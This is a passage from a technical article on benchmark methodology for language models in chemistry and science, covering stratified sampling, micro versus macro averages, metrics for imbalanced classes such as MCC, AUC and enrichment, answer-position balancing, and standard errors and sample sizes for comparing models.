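| Random draw from a large 70/30 pool | About 140 | About 60 | 3.30 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 3.16 |
| Proportional | 140 | 60 | 3.03 |
| Neyman | 131 | 69 | 3.02 |

Neyman allocation improves on proportional allocation by a hundredth of a point, because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong mark hardly changes over the middle of the accuracy range. It is 0.40 at 80% accuracy and 0.49 at 40%. Neyman allocation saves many items only in strata where a model answers nearly everything correctly or nearly everything wrongly, because the standard deviation is small there (0.14 at 98% accuracy).

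### When stratifying helps

Compared with a random draw, proportional sampling removes the part of the variance that comes from differences in accuracy between strata, so it does not reduce the variance if a model does equally well on every topic.

The GPQA-Diamond results in *ISOSCI* show how much the benefit of stratifying by subject can differ between models. With its reasoning mode off, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 81% in physics, 40% in chemistry and 74% in biology. Sampling each subject in proportion to its share of the questions would reduce the variance of the model's overall score by about 17%. GPT-4o-mini scored 44%, 30% and 37% in the same subjects, and the variance of its score would fall by about 2%.

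Strata based on difficulty can do better than topics because they better separate the items a model gets right from those it gets wrong. But it is hard to tell which items are difficult without running the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues had a smaller model answer every question ten times. They put the questions on which all ten answers agreed into one stratum and divided the rest into four by how much the answers varied. With 70 marked responses, their method had up to 28% less squared error than a random draw on benchmarks including MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.

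The method, which they call approximate Neyman allocation, stays close to proportional allocation. The team couldn't know the standard deviation in each stratum without marking everything, so they estimated it from the smaller model's consistency and added 0.75 to each estimate. Since the estimates can't exceed 0.5 before this addition, no stratum is sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another, apart from rounding.

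That caution seems wise. Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, simulated different sampling methods on sets of translations that experts had already rated in full. Compared with a random draw, proportional sampling by document reduced the average error by 8% for English to German and 14% for Chinese to English. When they used automatic quality scores to estimate the variances for Neyman allocation, the error was 25% and 23% higher than with a random draw. Neyman allocation gives too few items to a stratum that looks uniform but isn't. The error was higher still when they estimated the variances from the human ratings as they came in.

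More recent results are mixed. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of choosing which responses people should mark. On a dataset of 19 question-answering systems, an active sampling method, which favours responses whose automatic scores look uncertain, was more accurate than proportional sampling for only four systems. Another method used early human labels to decide how many items to take from each stratum, then moved those numbers part of the way back towards ones based on automatic scores alone. It had a lower error than the purely score-based numbers for 17 of the 19 systems, but did better in only one of eight tests on human preference data. The team suggests starting with proportional sampling, and there seems to be little reason to do anything more elaborate for most scientific benchmarks.

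### Too many small strata

Finer strata are more uniform, but a sample eventually has too few items to cover them all. In the English to German data, each expert had rated about 710 segments in documents of about ten segments each. A 5% sample is 36 segments, so roughly half of the 70 or so documents would have no sampled segments and therefore no value to use in the weighted score. Saldías and colleagues also tried grouping segments by automatic score. Groups of about 80 segments worked well, but the results got worse as the groups shrank towards the size of a document. A few items also provide little information about an individual stratum. A sample of 570 items from SuperGPQA's 285 subjects would have two items per subject, and a subject's variance can't be estimated from one item.

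Categories with too few items are often merged. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* took up to 150 items per narrow category and question format, and combined categories with fewer than 80 items into a miscellaneous group within the same broad subject. This keeps the counts reasonable, but a score for "miscellaneous science" isn't very informative.

### ReLE and separate samples for each model

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, apply Neyman allocation separately to every model. ReLE is a Chinese-language benchmark with 207,843 items, on which the team evaluated 304 models. The sampling has two stages:

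1. Each model answers a random 5% of every stratum, which gives an estimate *S* of how much its marks vary there.
2. The rest of the budget is divided in proportion to *W* × *S* / √*c*, where *c* is the cost of running one item. Sampling in a stratum stops once the confidence interval for the model's score there is narrow enough.

A model that answers almost every item in a stratum correctly soon stops receiving items from it. Fang and colleagues estimate that stopping early reduced the cost of evaluating all the models from $69,000 to $20,700. They also ran the full set on 50 models, and Spearman's rho between the rankings from the reduced and full sets was 0.96.

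A 5% pilot is large enough for ReLE because its 22 strata average over 9,000 items each. In a chemistry benchmark with 100 items per stratum, a 5% pilot would draw only five items from each. A model with 80% accuracy would get all five right about a third of the time, and the estimated variance for that stratum would then be zero.

ReLE weights each stratum by its size, so its target mix is the mix of items the team collected. Two-thirds of the items in its science and technology domain are mathematical reasoning. The breakdown by domain and ability adds up to 175,971 items instead of 207,843, so readers can't work out the exact weights.

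Giving each model its own sample doesn't favour any model on average, because the reweighting brings every score back to the same mix. (Raw averages would be a serious mistake here, since each model would in effect take a different test.) The cost is in precision. When two models answer the same items, the variance of the difference between their scores is

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

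Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so when two models answer the same items, the covariance between their marks is usually positive and part of the sampling error cancels in the difference. With independent samples the covariance is zero. If models A and B are again tested on 200 items each, drawn in proportion to stratum size, and their marks have a correlation of 0.5 within each stratum, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points with shared items and 4.5 points with separate samples. Separate samples would need about 400 items per model to match the precision of the 200 shared items.

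A design that estimates each model's score most accurately can therefore be worse for ranking the models. In ranking experiments by Liu, Zou and colleagues, designs with lower error for individual systems were sometimes worse at selecting the best one. ReLE's rho of 0.96 suggests little damage to its overall ranking, but rho would be much the same if many neighbouring models had swapped places.

Evaluators can easily keep most of the saving by shuffling each stratum once and having every model answer the items in that order, stopping at different points. Any two models will then have all the items in the shorter run in common.

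### How pooling lets one source dominate

Micro and macro averages both involve a choice about how much each topic counts. A *micro average* pools all items and weights them equally, so each topic's weight is its share of the pool. A *macro average* computes a score for each stratum and weights the strata equally, so a topic with 19 items counts as much as one with 250.

Those are the real numbers of biology items from two of the benchmarks in *ISOSCI*, which compares models with and without reasoning on several sets of science questions. When Abdaljalil and colleagues report results by subject, they pool the items and, as they point out, benchmarks with more items count for more. For biology, GPQA-Diamond supplies 19 and MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, supplies 250. The last two columns combine just these two sources:

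| Model | GPQA-Diamond biology (%) | MMLU-STEM biology (%) | Micro average (%) | Macro average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 57.9 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 64.4 |

GPT-4o-mini leads o3-mini by five points in the micro average but trails it by seven in the macro average. The micro average is nearly the MMLU-STEM score, so the graduate-level questions in GPQA-Diamond barely affect it. But the macro average is very noisy. On GPQA-Diamond, o3-mini got 11 biology questions right and GPT-4o-mini got 7, so o3-mini's lead in the macro average depends on four questions. When *ISOSCI*'s 72 biology problems are added as a third source, GPT-4o-mini leads in both averages.

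o3-mini's results also have an oddity that no weighting can fix. It scored 65% on the physics questions in GPQA-Diamond and 44% on those in MMLU-STEM, which are much easier. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude from reversals like this that the choice of benchmark determines whether reasoning models look useful. An extraction fault on the easier set seems at least as likely. It is worth checking that each source's score makes sense before arguing about how to combine them.

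### How much realistic changes in mix matter

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in ten languages, in which a small model labelled each item by subject. The team evaluated 15 open models on English and Korean items, then simulated 100 test sets of 1,000 items for each of four designs: a random draw, a draw stratified by subject, and draws that copied the subject mixes of MixEval and Chatbot Arena.

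In English, Qwen3-Next-80B came first under the random draw with 73.4%, ahead of Qwen3-30B with 72.6%. Under the Chatbot Arena mix, Qwen3-30B led by 74.4% to 72.7%. The subject scores suggest that the order changed because Qwen3-30B was ahead in science and technology, while Qwen3-Next-80B was ahead in humanities and social science, which are relatively rare in Chatbot Arena.

The rest of the ranking hardly moved, with four of the 105 pairs of models changing order between the random and Chatbot Arena mixes. The paper emphasises how often the distributions of ranks differed significantly, but with 100 simulations per design, even a small shift can be statistically significant. Differences between single subjects were much larger. Between science and art and sports, 29.5% of pairs changed order, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.4. A moderate change in a broad mix may therefore swap a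 few close models, but a general ranking could badly mislead a chemist who relies on it.

Errors in the subject labels probably hide some of the difference. The labelling model was right about 87% of the time on a validation set, and each wrong label puts an item in the wrong stratum, which makes the strata more alike. When the team deliberately altered 30% of the labels, the share of pairs that reversed fell to between 16% and 19%.

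A customised test of science and technology knowledge ranked Qwen3-Next-80B first, with 71.7% to Qwen3-30B's 70.3%, even though Qwen3-30B scored higher in both subjects. No weighting of the two subject scores could produce that order, so the customised test must have used different items or counted items with several labels differently. Someone choosing a model for science would want to know which explanation is correct.

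### One overall score or a profile by topic

The case for a single score is partly practical, since anyone who has to pick one model needs a ranking. Readers given only topic scores will weight them anyway, but less openly. A single score is also more precise because it uses every item. With 50 items per topic, a model's topic score has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so in a table of 20 topics some models will rank first on a few by luck. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* criticizes aggregate scores but still treats them as vital for tracking progress.

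An average summarises a model best when its abilities rise and fall together, and often they don't. In ReLE, the average correlation between pairs of its 22 abilities was 0.26. Fang and colleagues compared three sets of weights, favouring language, professional fields or reasoning, and found that each model's largest change in rank averaged 11.4 places. Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to twelfth. They call the instability severe, which is fair for Gemini 3 Pro but seems too strong for the table as a whole, since 11 places is less than 4% of the 304 in the ranking.

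BenchHub's results show a similar pattern. Among pairs of models within five points of each other in English, the median gap in overall accuracy was 1.24 points, but the typical gap within a subject was 4.70 points. The within-subject gap is larger partly because leads and deficits in different subjects cancel in the overall score but not in an average of absolute gaps. It is still large enough to matter to someone who works in one subject. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats o3-mini overall by 61% to 56%, but o3-mini leads in chemistry by 47% to 40%. That lead is only seven questions out of 93, which gives a chemist reason to test both models but is too little to show which is better.

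Evaluators can report a weighted total and the topic scores together with almost no extra work, since they need the topic scores to compute the total. They should give the weights with the total and the number of items with each topic score. Readers can then apply their own weights and find where the top-ranked model changes. If it changes only far from any weights they would plausibly use, they don't need to worry about the exact weights.

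## Balancing answer classes and choosing a metric

A benchmark can have a sensible mix of topics and still reward a model for giving the same answer every time. Suppose a toxicity test has 1,000 compounds and 80 of them are toxic. A model that always answers "not toxic" gets 92% accuracy. Topic weights don't help, because toxic compounds may be rare in every topic. *Class-balanced sampling* draws equal numbers of items for each correct label, or class, so the same model gets 50%.

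Balancing discards items, however, and changes what some metrics mean. It is often better to keep the lopsided set and choose a different metric.

### Why one class is usually rare

Most compounds have no effect on a given biological target, so testing a large collection yields few hits. *QSAR modelling of a large imbalanced aryl hydrocarbon activation dataset* started from a public screen with 204,513 inactive compounds and 925 active ones. MoleculeNet, a collection of datasets that many chemistry benchmarks draw on, includes similarly imbalanced ones. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring*, use five of its tasks, in which 0.18% to 46% of compounds are positive. In the HIV task, 1,443 of 41,127 compounds (3.5%) are positive. ClinTox covers compounds that failed clinical trials because they were toxic, and Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure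 in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, count 112 of them among 1,480 compounds (about 8%).

Data from published papers can over-represent active compounds, probably because chemists prefer to publish compounds that work. The training sets in *(Q)SAR Models of HIV-1 Protein Inhibition by Drug-Like Compounds* had too many highly active compounds. Other datasets are nearly balanced. *ToxLens* (2026) has 2,508 training compounds in one class and 2,319 in the other for the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria.

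Readers can't tell which case applies, so evaluators should report the *majority-class baseline* (the accuracy of always choosing the most common class) next to the models' accuracies.

### One model, several scores

In the test with 80 toxic compounds among 1,000, toxic is the positive class. *Sensitivity* is the share of positives that the model labels positive, and *specificity* is the share of negatives that it labels negative. Both measure the model's performance, whereas grader sensitivity measures the marking.

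A model with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 finds 56 of the toxic compounds (true positives, TP) and misses 24 (false negatives, FN). It clears 736 of the 920 harmless ones (true negatives, TN) and raises a false alarm on 184 (false positives, FP). The last column below gives its results on a sample that is half toxic:

| Metric | Formula | Always "not toxic", 8% toxic | Model, 8% toxic | Model, 50% toxic |
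|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 92% | 79.2% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 23% | 78% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | see below | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive calls that are right, and F1 combines it with sensitivity. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the model's labels and the true ones:

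MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1 to 1. For a model that always gives the same answer the formula becomes 0/0, which evaluators count as 0.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calculating it requires a score for each item, such as the probability the model assigns to "yes". If a model gives only yes or no and ties count as half, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

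Accuracy, precision, F1 and MCC depend on how common each class is, while sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy and AUC don't, provided the compounds within each class stay the same kind. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) gives a synthetic example in which a model has lower sensitivity and specificity on one test set than on another but higher accuracy and MCC, because one set is 90% positive and the other 60%. The paper proposes calculating MCC as if the classes were equal in size, which would give the model an MCC above 0.50 on both sets.

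Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) defend ordinary MCC in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that MCC is high only when all four counts are good. The example partly supports them. Three out of four alarms are false, which is not apparent from the balanced accuracy of 75%, while the MCC of 0.32 is appropriately low. However, Guesné and colleagues are right about comparisons between test sets, so ordinary MCC is safest when every model takes the same test.

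Another weakness of F1 is that it depends on which class counts as positive, as *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* describes. In MoleculeNet's blood–brain barrier dataset, 1,560 of 2,039 compounds cross the barrier. Always answering "crosses" gives an F1 of 0.87 if "crosses" is the positive class, but 0 if "doesn't cross" is. Swapping the classes doesn't change MCC, as the medical-imaging guide *ESR Essentials* notes.

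Wrong reference labels can distort sensitivity more when the positive class is rare. If 2% of the 920 harmless compounds are mislabeled as toxic, about 18 are added to the 80 real positives. A perfect model would then have a measured sensitivity of 82% (80 of 98). *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) treats label errors and class frequency together because both can make the measured figure differ from the true one.

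### Telling classes apart and choosing what to test

AUC and balanced accuracy are suitable for comparing how well models distinguish the classes. A laboratory deciding which compounds to test also needs to know how many predicted positives are real, because every false positive wastes a test. If it tests 100 compounds that the model above classifies as positive, it should expect 23 real positives, compared with 8 if it chose compounds at random. The result from the balanced sample alone would lead it to expect 78.

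Evaluators can calculate precision for any share of positives π:

precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

At the 3.5% of the HIV set, the same model's precision would be 11%.

Laboratories that screen compounds usually rank them and test only the top of the list. *Benchmarking Ligand-Based Virtual High-Throughput Screening with the PubChem Database* gives the example of a laboratory that tests 1,000 compounds from a library of 100,000. The order of the other 99,000 hardly matters, but it still affects AUC. *Enhancing Molecular Property Prediction with Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) also describes AUC as insufficient by itself for ClinTox, which has 12 negatives for every positive.

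The usual measure for the top of the list is the *enrichment factor*, the share of actives in the top 1% divided by their share in the whole set. Its maximum is one divided by the overall share of actives, which is 12.5 when 8% are active but only 2 in a balanced sample, so it is of little use when the classes are balanced.

Basu and Chakraborty want the metric to reflect the laboratory's budget and costs as well. For a fixed number of tests, they calculate

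score = share of all hits found − λ × share of picks that aren't hits − γ × share of candidates left undecided

where λ is the cost of a wasted test relative to the value of a hit. In their example, 100 candidates include 10 hits. One method picks ten compounds and gets eight hits. Another picks five, all of them hits, and leaves 50 undecided. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.3 they score 0.60 and 0.35, but once λ exceeds 2.25 the cautious method wins. A proof checker has verified the score's mathematical properties, which doesn't tell a laboratory what λ should be.

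### High accuracy without any skill

Park, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granular Rationale-Guided Molecular LLM for Property Prediction*, trained versions of a Llama model to predict molecular properties. One version received only the molecule's SMILES string. The full version also received a representation of the molecular graph and a ranked list of the substructures that mattered most to another model. Each figure is an average over three training runs:

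| Dataset and version | Accuracy (%) | MCC | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTox, SMILES only | 93.4 | 0.000 | 63.9 |
| ClinTox, full | 90.9 | 0.202 | 73.8 |
| HIV, SMILES only | 96.8 | 0.059 | 74.3 |
| HIV, full | 96.7 | 0.295 | 72.0 |

The SMILES-only version ranks first by accuracy on both HIV and ClinTox, but last by MCC. Park and colleagues conclude that it labels almost everything negative. That fits the HIV results, but its F1 on ClinTox was 48.4%, and answering "no" to everything would give 0. ClinTox here combines two questions, whether a drug failed trials for toxicity and whether it has regulatory approval. The version more likely gave the common answer to each every time, "no" to toxicity and "yes" to approval.

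The HIV result is better than its MCC alone would indicate. With an AUC of 74%, the version's probabilities separate active from inactive compounds to some extent, and slightly better than the full version's, but few active compounds reach the 50% probability that counts as a "yes". A lower threshold, chosen on separate data, might have fixed much of this. A poor MCC for a language model's yes-or-no answers can therefore come from a badly placed threshold as well as from a lack of chemical knowledge.

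*MolSight* (2026), which predicts properties from pictures of molecules, got 95.0% accuracy on a test set from the HIV data with 288 actives among 8,224 compounds. Always answering "inactive" would have scored 96.5%. The paper warns that the common class inflates accuracy, and it also reports an AUC of 0.776.

Measures of reliability can also hide poor results on a rare class. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov tested conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels meant to include the true one at a chosen rate, here 90%. On ClinTox, the sets included the true label for only 4.2% of the toxic compounds. Since there are 12 non-toxic compounds for each toxic one, covering about 97% of the non-toxic ones was enough to keep the overall rate near 90%.

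### Malaria drugs: three metrics, three orders

In *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery*, Ajala, Ashimiyu-Abdusalam and Adesina (2026) trained five open language models and two conventional machine-learning methods to predict which compounds act against the malaria parasite, then tested them on compounds structurally unlike those used in training.

| Model | AUC | MCC | Enrichment in top 1% |
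|---|---|---|---|
| TxGemma 9B | 0.732 | 0.554 | 4.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.706 | 0.477 | 3.66 |
| LlaSMol 7B | 0.702 | 0.564 | 4.99 |
| TxGemma 2B | 0.696 | 0.533 | 4.66 |
| Random forest | 0.683 | 0.258 | 2.58 |
| XGBoost | 0.665 | 0.216 | 1.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.638 | 0.441 | 4.63 |

Ranking the models by AUC and by enrichment gives orders that agree only weakly (Kendall's tau = 0.24). Gemma 2 9B, for example, comes last on AUC but third on enrichment. Ajala and colleagues recommend TxGemma 9B for comparing overall discrimination and LlaSMol for screening, which follows from what the two metrics measure. The choice of those two models is less certain than the general point that the best model depends on the metric, because each language model had only two runs. Some of the negatives were also compounds that the team assumed were inactive and added to assays with too few inactive results.

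The team also tested the open models with three to five worked examples instead of this training. LlaSMol then had an accuracy of about 80% and an MCC between 0.05 and 0.07. Its enrichment of 4.99 in the main experiment implies that at most about 20% of the test compounds there were active, so always answering "inactive" should give an accuracy of about 80% or more.

TxGemma 9B scored below 1%, but its MCC was about zero. A model that truly got 99% of yes-or-no questions wrong would have an MCC near −1, and reversing its answers would give an excellent predictor. Most of TxGemma's responses probably contained no readable answer, in which case the score reflects extraction failures more than knowledge of chemistry. Evaluators should report such responses separately for each class, since an unreadable answer about an active compound is also a missed hit.

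Two commercial models from 2025 were also tested with worked examples. With four examples, OpenAI's o3 had a higher AUC than Google's Gemini 2.5 (0.59 versus 0.53), but Gemini had higher enrichment (3.8 versus 1.6). Ajala and colleagues interpret the large variation in Gemini's enrichment between runs as evidence that it did not really understand the task. But each run used 500 molecules, so the top 1% was only five molecules, and one more hit among them would have changed the enrichment a lot.

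### How ChemLLMBench drew its samples

*What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents ChemLLMBench, an early chemistry benchmark for language models. According to the main text, the team drew 100 test items at random for each task. But according to the appendix, for molecular property prediction they drew at random only from balanced datasets. From highly imbalanced ones such as HIV, they took four items of the common class for each item of the rare one.

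A sample with four negatives for every positive is neither balanced nor representative of the natural class ratio. Always predicting the majority class gives 80% accuracy on this sample, compared with 96.5% on the full HIV set. The model with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.80 would have a precision of 47% on the sample and 11% on the full set. With only 20 positives, the standard error of the model's estimated sensitivity is about 10 percentage points.

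GPT-4 scored 98.6% on HIV without worked examples, which Guo and colleagues attribute to label-related information in the prompt. When they removed that information, the score fell to 62.8%, well below the 80% that answering "inactive" every time would get on a sample with four inactive molecules for each active one.

Later work has reused these small test sets. *ChemAmp* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 items per task and used accuracy as the main metric for molecular properties, but its table has no majority-class baseline. On HIV, GPT-4o scored 59%, DeepSeek-R1 51% and Llama3-70B 20%. If the items kept the 4:1 ratio of inactive to active molecules, answering "inactive" every time would have scored 80%, higher than all three models, and answering "active" every time would have scored 20%, the same as Llama3-70B.

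### What balancing throws away

Balancing two classes equally limits a sample to twice the size of the smaller class. ClinTox shrinks from 1,480 compounds to 224. Basu and Chakraborty's task with the rarest actives has 27 among 14,841 compounds, so a balanced sample would contain only 54 compounds.

As with topics, the evaluators can draw any number of items from each class, because balanced accuracy gives each class half the weight anyway. For the same example model, the options on ClinTox are:

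| Sample | Toxic | Non-toxic | Standard error of balanced accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 112 | 112 | 2.9 |
| Three non-toxic per toxic | 112 | 336 | 2.4 |
| Everything | 112 | 1,368 | 2.2 |

Most of the remaining error comes from the 112 toxic compounds, and adding more nontoxic compounds won't reduce it. When each response costs money, using all the toxic compounds and a few hundred randomly chosen nontoxic ones is a good compromise. Evaluators can still estimate accuracy at the natural class frequencies by weighting accuracy on toxic compounds by 8% and accuracy on nontoxic compounds by 92%.

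*Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, balancing the training data but leaving the test set unchanged. It uses macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 scores calculated with each class in turn as the positive one. This metric weights both classes equally but still depends on their frequency. For the example model, it is 0.61 at 8% positives and 0.75 in a balanced sample.

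Balancing classes within every topic makes the shortage worse. *MolSight* divides its HIV results by molecule size, and the group with more than 80 atoms has two actives among 38 compounds, so equal classes would leave four items. The next size group down has only four actives, yet *MolSight* cites the AUC of 0.90 there as evidence that the method handles large molecules well.

### Balancing the position of the correct option

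Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem when some letters are correct more often than others. If C is correct on 40% of four-option items, a model that always picks C scores 40% instead of the 25% it would score with balanced letters.

An uneven mix of correct letters can change a ranking even when models guess only on questions they can't answer. Suppose model A can answer 60% of four-option questions and picks C on the rest, while model B can answer 62% and picks at random on the rest. If C is correct on 40% of the questions each model can't answer, A scores 76% and B 71.5%. If each letter is correct equally often on those questions, A scores 70% and B still scores 71.5%, so the model that can answer more questions ranks first.

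Shuffling each item's options independently balances the correct letters only roughly. With 100 four-option items, there is about a 15% chance that C will be correct on 30 or more. It is safer to put the correct option in each position equally often, in random order, among items with the same topic and number of options. The evaluators then save the arrangement so that every model gets the same one.

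Spreading the correct answers evenly across the letters removes the advantage of favouring one letter. The preference can still make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly, and another shuffle of the options may change the ranking. Showing every four-option item four times, with the correct option once in each position, averages out much of this effect but takes four times as many queries.

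Some items need editing before their answer options are shuffled. "All of the above" has to stay last, and the letters in "both A and B" have to be replaced with the contents of those options.

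## How many questions are needed to order two models

Suppose two models answer the same 200 chemistry questions, and model A gets 60% right and model B 64%. Even if the evaluators extracted and marked every answer correctly, B may lead only because of which 200 questions they happened to draw. The chance of this depends on the number of questions and on how often both models get the same ones wrong.

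### The standard error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model would get a proportion *p* of that larger set right, a single mark is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging *n* independent marks divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

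SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is 3.5 percentage points for A and 3.4 for B. About 95% of random draws of questions give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so a 95% confidence interval for A runs from 53% to 67%. This interval is for what NIST calls generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider set of questions from which the 200 were drawn. If only accuracy on these 200 questions matters, the choice of questions adds no error.

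### The standard error of a difference

If A and B had answered separate sets of 200 items, their errors would be independent and the variances would add:

SE(unpaired) = √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.64 × 0.36/200) = 4.85 points

B's four-point lead would then be smaller than one standard error. But both models answered the same items, so the evaluators can compare them item by item. Suppose the marks fall like this:

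| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 112 | 8 |
| A wrong | 16 | 64 |

On each item, B's mark minus A's is 1, 0 or −1. The square of that difference is 1 on the 24 items where the models disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the share of disagreements, *D* = 12%. Subtracting the square of the mean difference δ gives the variance:

SE(paired) = √((*D* − δ²) / *n*) = √((0.12 − 0.04²) / 200) = 2.4 points

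The paired standard error is half the unpaired one because an unusually hard draw of items lowers both scores. The lead is 1.6 paired standard errors, still short of 1.96, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 8.8 points. The lead is also not significant at the 5% level in an exact test. If the models were equally good, each of the 24 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would happen 15% of the time.

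Many readers instead check whether the two models' own intervals overlap, which ignores the pairing. With 1,000 items and the same rates, the intervals would run from 57% to 63% and from 61% to 67%. These overlap even though the lead is 3.7 paired standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Readers can't calculate the paired standard error from the two published scores alone, because *D* depends on the marks for each item. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference and its standard error along with the scores.

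### How many items a four-point gap needs

Before running a test, evaluators can work out how many items it needs. To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed lead has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time (a *power* of 80%), the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²

where *V* is the variance of the difference on a single item. With separate items, *V* is 0.24 + 0.23 = 0.47, and a four-point gap needs about 2,300 items for each model. With shared items, *V* is 0.118 and the same gap needs about 580. The original test with 200 shared items would have found a true four-point gap significant only 38% of the time.

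The formula squares the gap, so small gaps require many more items. At the same 12% disagreement, a two-point gap requires about 2,350 shared items.

The 12% disagreement rate is also optimistic, and is more plausible for two versions of the same model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks *V* is close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one model's marks. At 60% accuracy that is 0.24, so the models disagree on about a quarter of the items, and detecting a four-point gap takes nearly 1,200 items. By the same rule, two models near 60% on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 items, would have to be almost ten points apart for the test to have 80% power.

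### Asking each question more than once

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get an item right once and wrong the next time. If *x* is its chance of getting a particular item right, the variance of a mark has two parts:

variance of a mark = variance of *x* across items + average of *x*(1 − *x*)

Sampling *K* responses per item and averaging the marks divides the second part by *K*. It leaves the first part alone, since that comes from some items being harder than others. In Miller's example, *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6. Four responses per item then halve the variance, and no number of responses can remove more than two-thirds of it. For two such models with a correlation of 0.5 between their values of *x*, the variance of the difference in *x* is also 1/12. On 198 items, ten responses per item instead of one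 then reduce the gap the test can detect from 12.8 to 6.8 points. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5, which come from using 1/9 for that variance.)

The benefit can be larger in practice. Wang found that when two models answer the same items, the randomness of their responses usually contributes more to the error than the choice of items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap needed for significance at 50% accuracy was typically:

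| Comparison | One response per item (points) | Averaged over many responses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 | 8 |
| Paired | 8 | 2–4 |

Repeated sampling is attractive for scientific benchmarks because another expert-written question can cost far more than another response. But ten responses to each of 200 questions still cover only 200 questions, so the standard error has to be calculated from the 200 question averages, not the 2,000 individual marks.

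Running a benchmark several times and reporting the spread of the scores, a common shortcut, measures only how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary. Wang gives the example of two models that always give the same answer to a given question and get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Their scores would not vary between runs, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

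Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are, doesn't solve the problem either. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, a model at zero temperature gets each item either always right or always wrong. The variance across items rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the previous sum of the variance across items and the variance between responses to the same item. Averaging repeated responses can no longer reduce it.

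### Related items and small samples

The formulas above assume independent items, but some benchmarks contain groups of related items. Cappello and colleagues' astronomy benchmark has five questions from each of 885 articles, and QCBench splits a problem with five parts into five items. A model that misreads the topic may get all five wrong, so five related items provide less information than five unrelated ones.

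Miller's remedy is to group related items into clusters and add up the deviations within each cluster before squaring:

SE² = (1/*n*²) × sum over clusters of (sum of (mark − average mark) within the cluster)²

If the marks in a cluster tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. To compare two models, the evaluators replace each mark in the formula with the difference between the two models' marks on that question.

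Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its standard error was three times the simple one, so it gives about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems that each appear in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it rose by a tenth. The astronomy benchmark probably falls in between. If marks on questions from the same article had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the 4,425 questions would give about as much information as 2,460 independent ones.

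The 1.96 rule is also less accurate for small samples, because it relies on an approximation that improves as *n* grows. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), with 100 items, intervals that should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time do so only 92.5% of the time. When measured accuracy is near 0% or 100%, the intervals can be far too narrow. For example, a model that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero, so its interval includes only 100%.

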